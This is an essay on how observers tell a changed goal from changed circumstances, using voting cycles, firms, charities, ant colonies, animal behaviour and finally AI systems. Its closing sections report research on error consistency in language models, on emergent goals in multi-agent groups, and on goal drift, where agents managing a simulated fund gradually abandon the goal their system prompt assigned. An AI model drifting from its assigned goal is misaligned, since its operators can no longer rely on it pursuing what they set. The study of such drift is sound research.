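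In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Coloured tokens stood in for time, so for a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 and a grey one 0.81. Three quarters of these "social planners" were present-biased, like the couple, and fewer than two per cent were time consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up the payoffs, while the others also seemed to dislike inequality. Because nobody had to wait for anything and one person made each choice, the experiments show how people balance the interests of others who differ in patience, but are weaker evidence about what couples and boards do when they argue over a decision.

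Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too demanding. In ordinary usage, a group is time consistent if it carries out its plans. Jackson and Yariv also require the group to evaluate the future the same way at every date. Without that requirement, the couple can keep to their plan by letting their weights change. Millner and Heal prove that the couple must multiply each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor every period, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

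After ten periods, the patient partner's share is 0.9¹⁰/(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰), or about 99.7 per cent. The couple then value the 13 at about 11.7 and wait for it, as planned. This keeps their choices consistent but leaves the impatient partner with almost no say. One defence is that he cared very little about the tenth period when they made the plan. He may answer that he cares about it now, and that nobody else involved has to live by what they wanted ten periods ago.

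One can also describe the couple as giving constant weights to each partner's lifetime utility, counted from the day they made the plan. Millner and Heal show that these constant weights lead to the same choices as the changing ones. An observer could therefore attribute the same decisions to a fixed goal or to a goal that gradually shifts towards the patient partner, and no further decision would distinguish the two.

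### The order of the votes

Three councillors have to set the budget for parks and roads. Farah wants to spend 20 million euros on each. Greg wants 30 million for parks and 20 for roads, and Hana wants 20 for parks and 30 for roads. Each councillor prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph with parks on one axis and roads on the other. Parks and roads currently get 23 million each. The chair decides which alternative the council considers next, and the winner of each vote becomes the new budget.

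| Budget (parks, roads) | Distance from Farah's ideal | From Greg's | From Hana's | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (present budget) |
| 25, 25 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Greg and Hana |
| 25, 16 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 14.9 | Farah and Greg |
| 14, 20 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 | Farah and Hana |
| 30, 35 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 11.2 | Greg and Hana |

A majority supported each change, yet the last budget is worse for all three councillors than the first. Total spending rose from 46 million to 65 million, which is more than any of them wanted.

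In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this council is not unusual. His result, now called the chaos theorem, is that if majority rule has no equilibrium, meaning no option that can survive a vote against every other, then all the options belong to a single cycle. A chair who controls the agenda can therefore lead the council from any budget to any other.

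Black showed that on a single issue, the median voter's favourite is usually such an equilibrium. With two or more issues, an equilibrium exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged in an unusually balanced way, for example with one voter in the middle and the others in pairs on exactly opposite sides. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result from distances on a graph to any continuous utility functions, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He noted that the agenda can lead even to options that everyone likes less than some alternative, as it did in the council.

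Over these four votes, the council first raised spending on both parks and roads, then cut roads, then cut parks, then sharply raised both. The chair's wishes would predict the outcome much better than any goal attributed to the council. If the chair, who never needed to vote, wanted a budget of 30 and 35 all along, that one fixed goal explains the whole sequence. A journalist covering the votes may still report that the council keeps changing its priorities.

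Real legislatures are steadier than this, partly for a geometrical reason. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller use the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with at least half of the voters' ideals on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. A single vote can move the outcome away from the centre of the yolk by at most the circle's diameter. For the three councillors the diameter is about 5.9 million, so the chair would need at least 18 votes to get from the present budget to one 100 million from the centre. Moves towards the centre are much easier. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

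A voter who saw where the chair's agenda was leading could also have voted against an attractive change to avoid the ones that would follow. The chair has to know everyone's preferences well enough to choose each motion, and the council has to be patient enough to keep voting.

The study notes *Shepsle, K. (1979), Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (2016) describe how the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle responded to McKelvey by considering votes on one issue at a time. If the councillors vote on parks alone, their ideals are 20, 20 and 30, and the median of 20 wins. The same happens with roads, so the council settles on 20 for each, and no motion that changes only one of the two amounts can win a majority. Political scientists call this a structure-induced equilibrium because it depends on the rules of procedure. In an open vote, a budget of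 25 and 25 would defeat 20 and 20, since both Greg and Hana would get closer to their ideals.

A council that kept to 20 and 20 for decades would seem to have a settled goal, and an observer who assumed it had that goal would usually predict its decisions correctly. Those predictions could fail as soon as the council allowed amendments that cover both issues at once, even with the same three members.

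### Goals that take turns

The councillors voted on their disagreement, but many organisations never resolve theirs. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated a company as a coalition of people who want different things. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

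Cyert and March thought companies cope with conflicting goals partly by attending to them one at a time. A firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers may do first one and then the other. Suppose a furniture factory wants no more than five late orders and 10,000 euros of overtime a week. In March it has twelve late orders and spends 6,000 euros on overtime, so the managers add shifts. By May late orders have fallen to three, but overtime has reached 14,000 euros, so the managers cut the extra shifts. In July late orders are back up to eleven.

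The factory's sales department has wanted punctual deliveries throughout, and its accountants have wanted low costs, though a supplier might conclude that the factory cared about punctuality in March and about costs in May. The simple rule "work on whichever target we are missing" predicts all the changes in the factory's priorities. When the factory misses both targets at once, the rule doesn't determine which comes first, and the decision may depend on which department complains more loudly. If the factory can't meet both targets with its present staff and machines, it may alternate between them indefinitely and pay for every change of shifts.

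The evidence that firms attend to their goals in turn is more limited than the idea's fame suggests. Hu's 2012 dissertation on the car industry, *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, observed that empirical studies of how firms allocate attention had covered at most two goals. Firms with ten goals may not attend to them in turn.

Targets can also change. Cyert and March held that firms adjust their aspirations in response to past performance. After a year with hardly any late orders, the factory's managers may decide that three a week is the acceptable limit. The factory will then add shifts when four orders are late in a week, a number it would have ignored a year earlier, even if no manager cares more about punctuality than before.

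Policies can also come from bargains within the coalition. Gibbons explains that Cyert and March thought coalition members often offer one another policy commitments in return for support. In his example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisations instead of finance and accounting. An outsider will think the school has decided to specialise in strategy. If the next dean builds a majority around finance, the school will reverse direction, even though no professor has changed their mind about which field matters more.

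Herbert Simon doubted that one should look for a single goal. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that a decision in an organisation usually has to satisfy a whole set of constraints, and that it makes more sense to call the set the goal than any one constraint in it. People may single out one constraint as "the goal" because it prompted the search for a new plan or because they are trying to maximise it, but this choice can be fairly arbitrary.

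Suppose the furniture factory can choose among three plans. The first costs 80,000 euros a week and leads to nine late orders, the second costs 90,000 and leads to five, and the third costs 100,000 and leads to three. A manager who minimises costs, with a limit of five late orders, picks the second plan. So does a manager who minimises late orders, with a limit of 95,000 euros. An observer can't tell from this decision which of them is in charge. If a consultant finds a fourth plan that costs 95,000 and leads to four late orders, only the second manager will switch to it.

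People often satisfice instead of minimising anything, which means they search until some option is good enough on every count and then stop. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes satisficing as Simon's alternative to maximising. Two branches of a firm that satisfice under identical constraints can adopt quite different plans because they considered the options in a different order. An observer who assumes that each branch chose the best plan available will attribute two different goals to them.

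Gibbons describes Simon as asking why organisations are more rational than their members, and March as asking why they are less rational. Gibbons thinks organisations can be both, though he finds March's question more useful for understanding real organisations.

### New members

A charity has a hundred members. Sixty want it to spend 20 per cent of its budget overseas, and forty want it to spend 60 per cent. Every year, five members who want 20 per cent leave and five who want 60 per cent join. After two years the groups are equal, and after three those who want 60 per cent lead by 55 to 45. If the charity votes by majority, its overseas spending rises in the third year from 20 to 60 per cent of the budget.

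A newspaper would report that the charity had changed its mind that year, although none of its long-standing members had. If the charity had averaged its members' wishes instead of holding a vote, its spending would have risen by two points a year, from 36 to 42 per cent, and the newspaper might not have noticed the change. The same turnover in members can therefore look like a sudden change of mind or a gradual drift, depending on how the charity combines their wishes.

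One can separate the two sources of change in an average. Let s be the share of members of each kind and g the spending that they want, so that the group's average is the sum of s × g over all kinds. When both shares and wishes change,

change in the average = Σ (change in s) × old g + Σ new s × (change in g).

The first sum is the effect of changes in who is in the group, and the second is the effect of changes in what members want. For the charity, the second sum is zero, and the first is −0.15 × 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 6 percentage points, which is the whole change.

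Turnover has this effect only if it is selective. If those who leave and those who join have the same mix of views as the group, the average stays where it was, although it can still shift by chance in a small committee. Selection may also reinforce itself. Once the charity works mainly overseas, it will tend to attract people who like that work, and the others have a new reason to leave. But an organisation can also use selection to keep its goal, by admitting only people who share it. A monastery that does this can replace every monk over a century and still pursue the same goal.

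Traders also enter and leave markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) studies markets where people bet on events such as elections, and treats the price as an average of the traders' beliefs weighted by the dollars they commit. Suppose every trader gives a candidate a 50 per cent chance, and then newcomers who give the candidate a 70 per cent chance arrive with an equal amount of money. The average rises to 60 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the candidate. The mix of traders does not affect the price in the special case where every trader holds the correct belief.

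Turnover can even undo market selection. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* models a market in which people die and new ones replace them. The wealthy set the price, and they are wealthy because they were right in the past. If everyone lived forever, the people whose beliefs are most accurate now would eventually ruin them, but these people die before their better forecasts pay off. The market therefore gives the most weight to the beliefs of people who were right in the past, even when others are more accurate now.

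### Whether there was a goal to change

The charity is the clearest case of a goal that changed. It now spends three times as much overseas as it did three years earlier, with the same budget and the same facts. It had a goal before the change, at least on this question, because spending is a single quantity on which majority voting gave a stable answer. The only doubt is whether it is still the same group. Few people would deny that it is when 15 of its hundred members have been replaced, but if all hundred had been replaced, one might prefer to say that a different charity was using the old name.

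The council had no goal to change. With the same budget and the same facts, it could move in several directions depending on the next motion, and its majority preferences form a cycle, as the bakery's did. Voting on one issue at a time gives it something that works like a goal, but that goal belongs to the councillors and their rules together. If the councillors changed the rules, they could change the goal of that larger system without changing their own wishes.

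The neighbours' robot is the opposite case, because its goal stayed fixed and only seemed to change. It chooses differently after the rain because it has new information, and the owners agreed in advance how it should respond to that information. Anyone who had read their contract could have predicted the shift. An observer who allows only fixed weightings of the two owners' utilities will have to report a new goal after every storm, and Critch and Russell's proof shows that no choice of weights avoids this.

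The couple are a harder case, because the answer depends on how one describes their options. If the options are described as "10 now or 13 next period", the couple choose the same way every time, by the same rule. If they are dated, as 10 in June or 13 in July, then in January the couple prefer the 13 and in June they prefer the 10, though they have learned nothing new in between. The dated description is more useful to anyone who relies on their plans, such as a bank that lends them money. By that description, their goal changes whenever their preference switches, and they never had one goal for the whole year. They could have had one by letting their weights shift as Millner and Heal describe, or by putting the money where neither partner could reach it until July.

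Whether the furniture factory has a fixed goal depends on what counts as a goal. It never had a single quantity to maximise, but it did have a set of targets. As long as these stay the same, the switch from punctuality to costs only looks like a change of goal. When the managers tighten the limit on late orders, the goal does change, and the factory responds differently to the same four late orders. The employees could give the same answers about what they personally want in both cases, so a survey of them would miss the change, but comparing the managers' targets would reveal it.

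## How to tell a changed goal from changed circumstances

The furniture factory's managers can say what their targets are, but most distributed systems have no targets to compare. An observer has to work from the system's behavior and circumstances.

Suppose forty independent fishing boats share a harbour and have caught mostly cod for years. An observer has predicted their movements well by assuming the fleet's goal is to catch as much cod as possible. This spring the boats start to bring in mackerel. The change has at least six possible explanations.

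| Explanation | How it might apply to the fleet | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Skippers who prefer mackerel have replaced many of the old ones | The boats go for mackerel even when cod is as plentiful, legal and well paid as before |
| New subgoal | The skippers need mackerel as bait for cod | The mackerel ends up on cod hooks, and the boats return to cod once they have enough |
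| New information | The skippers have heard that the cod have moved away | Boats that missed the news still look for cod |
| New constraint | The government has cut the cod quota | Boats with unused quota still fish for cod |
| Noise | A few crews happened to run into mackerel | The change is small and irregular, and soon disappears |
| Wrong first attribution | The fleet was always after money, and cod used to pay best | In earlier years, too, boats left the cod whenever another fish paid better |

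A system's goal has changed, in the strict sense, only if the system makes different choices in the same circumstances with the same information. The most direct test is to restore the old circumstances. Suppose a fishing fleet switches from cod to mackerel after its cod quota is cut. If the quota goes back up and the boats return to cod, the quota was probably the cause. If they keep catching mackerel, the goal may have changed, but the observer should first check whether anything else is still different, such as whether the skippers have sold their cod nets.

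Information is harder to restore, because nobody can make the skippers forget what they have heard. An observer can instead compare groups that know different things. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010) examines how an ant colony's earlier knowledge of its surroundings affects its move to a new nest. As the title indicates, a colony that has gathered information early can improve its speed, accuracy and cohesion together. An observer unaware of this early exploration might think the colony was in more of a hurry than its neighbours.

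If we attribute the wrong goal to a system at first, we can easily mistake our error for a change in its goal, because in both cases the goal we attributed stops fitting its behavior. Past behavior can help us tell them apart, because if the fleet was always after money, that goal must also explain the years when it fished for cod. If cod paid best in every one of those years, we can't tell from the old records which of the two goals it had (a case of non-identifiability).

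### Ants in harsh conditions

Ant colonies choosing a new home are a well-studied case of behaviour that seems to reveal two goals. In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003) tested how colonies of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* (then called *Leptothorax albipennis*) chose between nests under benign and harsh conditions. The colonies chose faster and were less discriminating when conditions were harsh. One could say that a colony wants the best available home in good weather and any shelter in bad weather.

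Franks and colleagues found that colonies in harsh conditions had discovered all the alternative nests before they began to move. Their mistakes were therefore errors of judgement rather than failures to find the better nests.

These ants use a quorum, meaning that scouts start carrying their nestmates to a site quickly only after they have met enough other ants there. Franks and colleagues found that colonies lower the quorum in harsh conditions. This saves time but lets a few mistaken scouts commit the whole colony. Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues compare these colonies to primate brains in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*. In both, separate populations of neurons or ants gather evidence for each option, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. A lower threshold makes the decision faster but less accurate.

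A single fixed goal can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose that a colony loses h units of welfare for every hour it spends without a home, and 100 units if it ends up in the worse nest. Its expected loss is then

loss = h × hours + 100 × chance of choosing the worse nest.

The numbers below are invented.

| Quorum | Hours needed | Chance of the worse nest | Loss if h = 1 | Loss if h = 5 | Loss if h = 15 |
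|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ants | 1 | 30% | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| 8 ants | 3 | 12% | 15 | 27 | 57 |
| 15 ants | 6 | 5% | 11 | 35 | 95 |

The quorum with the lowest loss is 15 in calm weather (h = 1) and 3 in very harsh weather (h = 15). The formula stays the same throughout, and the weather changes only how heavily time counts toward the loss.

Two conditions can't show that colonies follow such a formula, because one can choose values of h afterwards to fit any pair of quorums. A third condition, moderately bad weather, would be more informative. The fixed trade-off predicts an intermediate quorum in that weather, and a return to the high quorum as soon as the weather improves. Someone who thinks colonies have one goal in good weather and another in bad has no particular reason to expect an intermediate quorum.

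The trade-off may involve cohesion as well as speed and accuracy. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* reports experiments on 32 colonies of the same species that varied urgency but kept accuracy constant. The colonies could decide quickly and be less united, or decide slowly and stay together much better. Someone who measured only speed and accuracy would have missed the hurried colonies' loss of cohesion.

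Better decisions don't always take longer. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, but took no longer to decide. A colony that starts to choose better may therefore have become more careful, or it may just have an easier choice.

### How people attribute a change of goal

People constantly make such judgements with little evidence. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next stop.

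Baker and colleagues turned these explanations into models. Each model assumes that an agent usually takes an efficient path to its goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal).

The fixed-goal model has to treat every detour as noise. The changing-goal model includes a probability, γ, that the agent changes its goal after any move. The subgoal model allows a stop on the way to the final goal. A fourth model is a rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved towards. It is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1.

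Participants watched a dot move around a grid with a wall in it. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths to a goal and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place.

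The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, corrected for the advantage more flexible models have in fitting any data.

| Model | During the path | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

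Paths near a gap in the wall account for most of the differences in the first experiment. If the dot goes round the wall instead of through the gap, people think it is probably not heading for B, because the gap would have been a short cut. As long as the dot's next moves fit A and B equally well, people still rate A nearly twice as likely. The rule of thumb doesn't take the detour into account, so it rates the two about equally. If the dot then turns clearly towards B, people switch to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rates A as more likely.

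The fixed-goal and subgoal models produce the same answer for every point on a path, but in the second experiment people's answers differed from point to point, so these models were bound to fit badly. People were also readier to see changes of goal. The best-fitting value of γ rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, although the paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task itself may have encouraged this. They had also told the second group that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". How often observers find a change of goal may therefore depend partly on how they are asked.

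The third experiment reversed the ranking. The dot sometimes made a detour through the same spot from several starting places. People concluded that it meant to visit that spot, and expected it to do so again from a new starting place. They were more confident when the detour was long. In the changing-goal model, each detour was an arbitrary change of goal and more such changes were likely to follow, so its predictions were poor.

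People therefore use both ideas, and choose between them roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. The experiments don't show that the participants' conclusions were true, because the dots had no goals and only followed paths the experimenters had drawn. The participants were also told that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the available answers did not include a dot having no goal. Someone watching a market or a council can't assume that it has a goal.

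### Twenty moves

A calculation shows how well observation can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an agent makes ten moves towards X, reaches it, and then makes ten moves towards Y. Each explanation predicts a move's direction correctly 90 per cent of the time.

If the agent wanted X throughout, ten of its moves were right and ten were wrong. The probability of this path is

0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

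Now suppose instead that the agent has a 5 per cent chance of changing its goal between any two moves, and that it did so once, after the tenth. All twenty moves then fit. There are 19 gaps between the moves, 18 without a change and one with, so the probability is

0.9²⁰ × 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024.

The agent may also have planned from the start to visit X and then Y. If the observer thought beforehand that one agent in a hundred has this plan, the probability is

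0.9²⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0012.

The change of goal explains the path about 70 million times better than the fixed goal of X. But it is only twice as probable as the plan, and that advantage comes entirely from the observer's assumptions. The two would be equally probable if he had given the plan a prior probability of 2 per cent, and the plan would be slightly more probable if he had put the chance of a change at 1 per cent per move.

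Further observation helps only slowly. After about fourteen more moves towards Y, the plan would be as likely as a changed goal, because an agent prone to changing its goal would have had many chances to change it again.

A quicker test is to start the agent on a second trip with X back within reach, from a place where X and Y lie in different directions. An agent whose only goal is now Y should go straight there, while one that visits X on every trip should go to X first. Three moves towards Y would raise the odds of a changed goal from 2:1 to more than 1,000:1.

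This test doesn't work for an errand that needs doing only once. A woman who has posted her letter has no reason to go back to the postbox, so the observer has to find out what the visit achieved, for instance by looking for the letter.

Moving X can also reveal a constraint. Suppose somebody takes X away just before the agent reaches it, and the agent heads for Y. It may have stopped wanting X, or it may be choosing Y as the best thing left. If it turns back when X reappears, it was heading for Y only because X was gone.

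### Goals that fade in and out

A model with one sudden switch fits badly if an animal gradually becomes less thirsty or more tired. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, allow for this by mixing several goals in proportions that vary over time. The reward that an animal gets from being at place s at time t is

r(s, t) = Σ over maps k of α_k(t) × u_k(s).

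Each "goal map" u_k gives every place a fixed reward. One map might reward only the place with water, and another only the way home. The weight α_k(t) is how much map k counts at time t. The method assumes that the weights change slowly and that the animal chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one. It estimates the maps while holding the weights constant, then the weights while holding the maps constant, and repeats this until both stop changing. Ashwood and colleagues first tried it on simulated animals whose maps and weights they knew, and it recovered both accurately.

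Ashwood and colleagues then applied the method to recordings of mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one place in the maze, while another ten were not thirsty and had no water there. For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, and the home map overtook it after about six seconds. For the mice that weren't thirsty, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that made much of the maze attractive but the entrance unattractive. On trips held back for testing, this model predicted the mice's decisions much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward.

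The mice may not have changed their goals in the strict sense. A thirsty mouse may enter the maze intending to drink and then go home, which is the same kind of plan as "visit X, then Y". The method would describe this plan as a falling weight on water and a rising weight on home. The fixed-reward methods could attach rewards only to places, so they could not represent "water, until I have drunk". Their failure rules out a fixed goal defined only by places, but perhaps not one that also depends on thirst.

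Later methods partly meet this objection. Animals decide partly based on what has already happened to them, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) allows rewards both to switch and to depend on the past. This reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of a past event for a new goal.

Researchers also disagree about whether the changes are gradual. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces the slowly varying weights with sudden switches between reward functions. Its results on several animal datasets suggest that sudden switches describe the behaviour better. Averaging can also produce a smooth curve. Ashwood and colleagues fitted one set of weights to about 200 trips by several mice. If half the mice had abruptly lost interest in water after four seconds and the other half after eight, the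 estimated weight could still have declined gradually.

To apply the method to a group, an observer would first need evidence that the group can be treated as one decision-maker. The observer would then have to list the group's possible states and actions, and the effect of each action. For a mouse in a maze, the state is just its location. A colony of 100 ants spread over five sites has about 4.6 million possible states, even counting only how many ants are at each site. Ashwood and colleagues learn a separate reward for every state and warn that their method may not scale to much larger problems. The observer could record only which site has the most ants, but that would discard much of the information that guides the ants' next decisions.

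The method also needs more than a hundred trips. A biologist could collect that many moves from many colonies, if the colonies share the same goal maps and change their weights at similar times, but a company has only one history. Even with enough data, a change in the weights could mean that members of the group have gained or lost influence, as Ines and Karl did after the rain, while each still wants the same thing.

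### Consistent error and scatter

Noise should look different from a new goal if one can observe the same situation many times. A system with a different goal should miss the old target in the same direction each time, while noise should scatter its results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask how AI models fail. They split the average error into two parts:

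error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is the average squared distance of the results from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the system always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average to zero.

Suppose that three buildings should each be at 20 degrees, and somebody takes the temperature on four mornings.

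| Building | Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Second | 15, 25, 15, 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Third | 21, 29, 21, 29 | 25 | 16 | 41 | 0.39 |

The first two buildings have equally large errors, but only the first behaves as if its target were 25.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all language models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. They usually ran each question or task at least 30 times, with different random choices each time. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent than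 those of smaller models, but this trend was noisy.

Hard questions take longer, so the first result might reflect difficulty instead of length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance but were about as accurate. But a model may reason for longer because its reasoning is already confused, in which case length would be a symptom of the confusion. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the original paper's experiments do not determine its conclusion.

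The word "incoherence" has caused the most dispute. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical definition and the ordinary meaning. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepts that a program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent under the technical definition. In the discussion of RobertM's post, someone replying on the authors' behalf proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and adds that the authors did not study whether errors within a single attempt agree with one another.

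That second kind of consistency matters for attributing goals. The alternating temperatures in the second building might come from a faulty heating system, or from two tenants who use the building on alternate days, one wanting 15 degrees and the other 25. The variance is the same in both cases, but the tenants pursue a definite goal each day. An observer could tell the difference by opening a window in the middle of the day. If the temperature returned to 15 on one tenant's days and to 25 on the other's, that would suggest two goals.

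Consistent error is ambiguous too. The first building may have a new target of 25, or it may still have the old target and a thermometer that reads five degrees too low. Separating bias from variance helps to identify noise, but it can't distinguish a new goal from inaccurate information. To tell those apart, someone could replace the thermometer and see whether the building returns to its old temperature.

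Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked animals, AI models, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by how coherent they seemed. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions, and they may mix two things. A commenter on RobertM's post observes that some of the survey's questions are about whether an entity wants something specific and well defined, while another is about whether its parts work against each other. The two are different, since a hospital can have many complicated aims and still be well coordinated.

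To measure a group's bias and variance directly, an observer needs a target, because bias is defined relative to one. For a colony or a fleet, the target has to come from an earlier judgment about the group's goal, and if that judgment was wrong, the bias measures the observer's mistake. The observer also needs repeated trials from the same starting point. One can restart a language model exactly as it was, but a group learns from earlier trials. The acorn ants moved faster in later trials, even after four to seven days in their home nest between trials. Testing many groups once each avoids this problem, but a set of colonies with different fixed preferences would then look like one erratic colony.

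Unlike an individual, a group can also average out its members' errors. Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Suppose each scout in an ant colony overrates a certain nest by 1 point on average, with a variance of 25. For a single scout, variance makes up 25/26 of the expected squared error, or 96 per cent. If the colony averages 100 independent estimates, the variance falls to 0.25 while the squared bias is still 1, so variance makes up only 20 per cent. The colony will seem to have a steady preference for that nest, though each scout's error is mostly random. This requires the scouts to judge independently. If they copy one another, an early accident can spread through the whole colony. A group whose errors become more consistent may therefore only have grown, or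 begun to pool its members' judgements better.

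## Goals and goal changes in groups of AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a program that runs code. Groups of AI agents are easier to study than ant colonies or companies because researchers can restart a language model exactly as it was and can read most of what the agents write to one another. But such groups are new, and they were still fairly rare in February 2025, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their dangers. One of the seven risk factors it lists is emergent agency, in which harmless systems combine to acquire goals or capabilities of a different kind from their own. The paper warns that groups of agents might develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

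*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a later article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey, argues that recent events have borne out these warnings. It adds that a group may lack some of its members' properties and may have others that no member has.

Showing that a group has a new goal takes different evidence from showing that it has a new capability. Four people can carry a piano upstairs even if none of them could lift it alone. The group has a new capability, but its goal is not new, because each member already wanted the piano upstairs. To attribute a new goal to a group of agents, an observer has to show that treating the group as one agent predicts more of its behavior than knowing what each member was trying to do.

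### Goal drift in a single agent

The members of the charity and the town council still wanted the same things while their groups changed direction. AI agents may be less constant and show goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal they were given. If a group's members drift, the group's behaviour can change even though its rules and surroundings stay the same.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Like Dennett, they judged the agents by their behaviour and made no claims about what went on inside them. They gave each agent a goal in its system prompt (its standing instructions), either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. No shares served both goals. In each simulated quarter, the agent read the latest prices and could buy or sell shares.

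In the first experiment, agents ran the fund for 30 quarters under pressure to change course. They received unhappy emails from employees and investors, and news articles about the success of rival funds, but nobody directly told them to adopt a different goal. Let φ₀ be the share of its available money that an agent spends on shares that serve its goal without this pressure, and φ₁ the share with it. Then

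drift = φ₀ − φ₁, or 0 if φ₁ is larger.

An agent that spends 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent under it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 runs. Because increases count as zero, random variation alone gives a slightly positive average. For example, an agent that spends 80 per cent without pressure and either 75 or 85 per cent under it would score 0.05 half the time and 0 the other half.

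The four models, all from 2024, drifted much more than that. Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when Arike and colleagues added to the system prompt that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely.

The effect of this addition suggests that many of the agents had not changed their goals in the strict sense. A fund manager whose goal was always to serve his investors has a reason to invest differently if they keep writing to him about emissions, because he learns something about what they want. Other results fit this explanation. Emails worked better when they argued that a change would help somebody, such as a pension fund, than when they bluntly demanded one. The more capable models also responded more strongly to the clearer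 prompt, as one would expect if they were trying to work out what their employers meant.

This explanation doesn't work as well for the second experiment. Agents with the emissions goal first had to pursue profit as a means to it, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. All of them had the clearer prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares in the version without outside pressure, but it kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases.

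Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the text caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The agents mostly drifted much less. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue their earlier pattern of behavior. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

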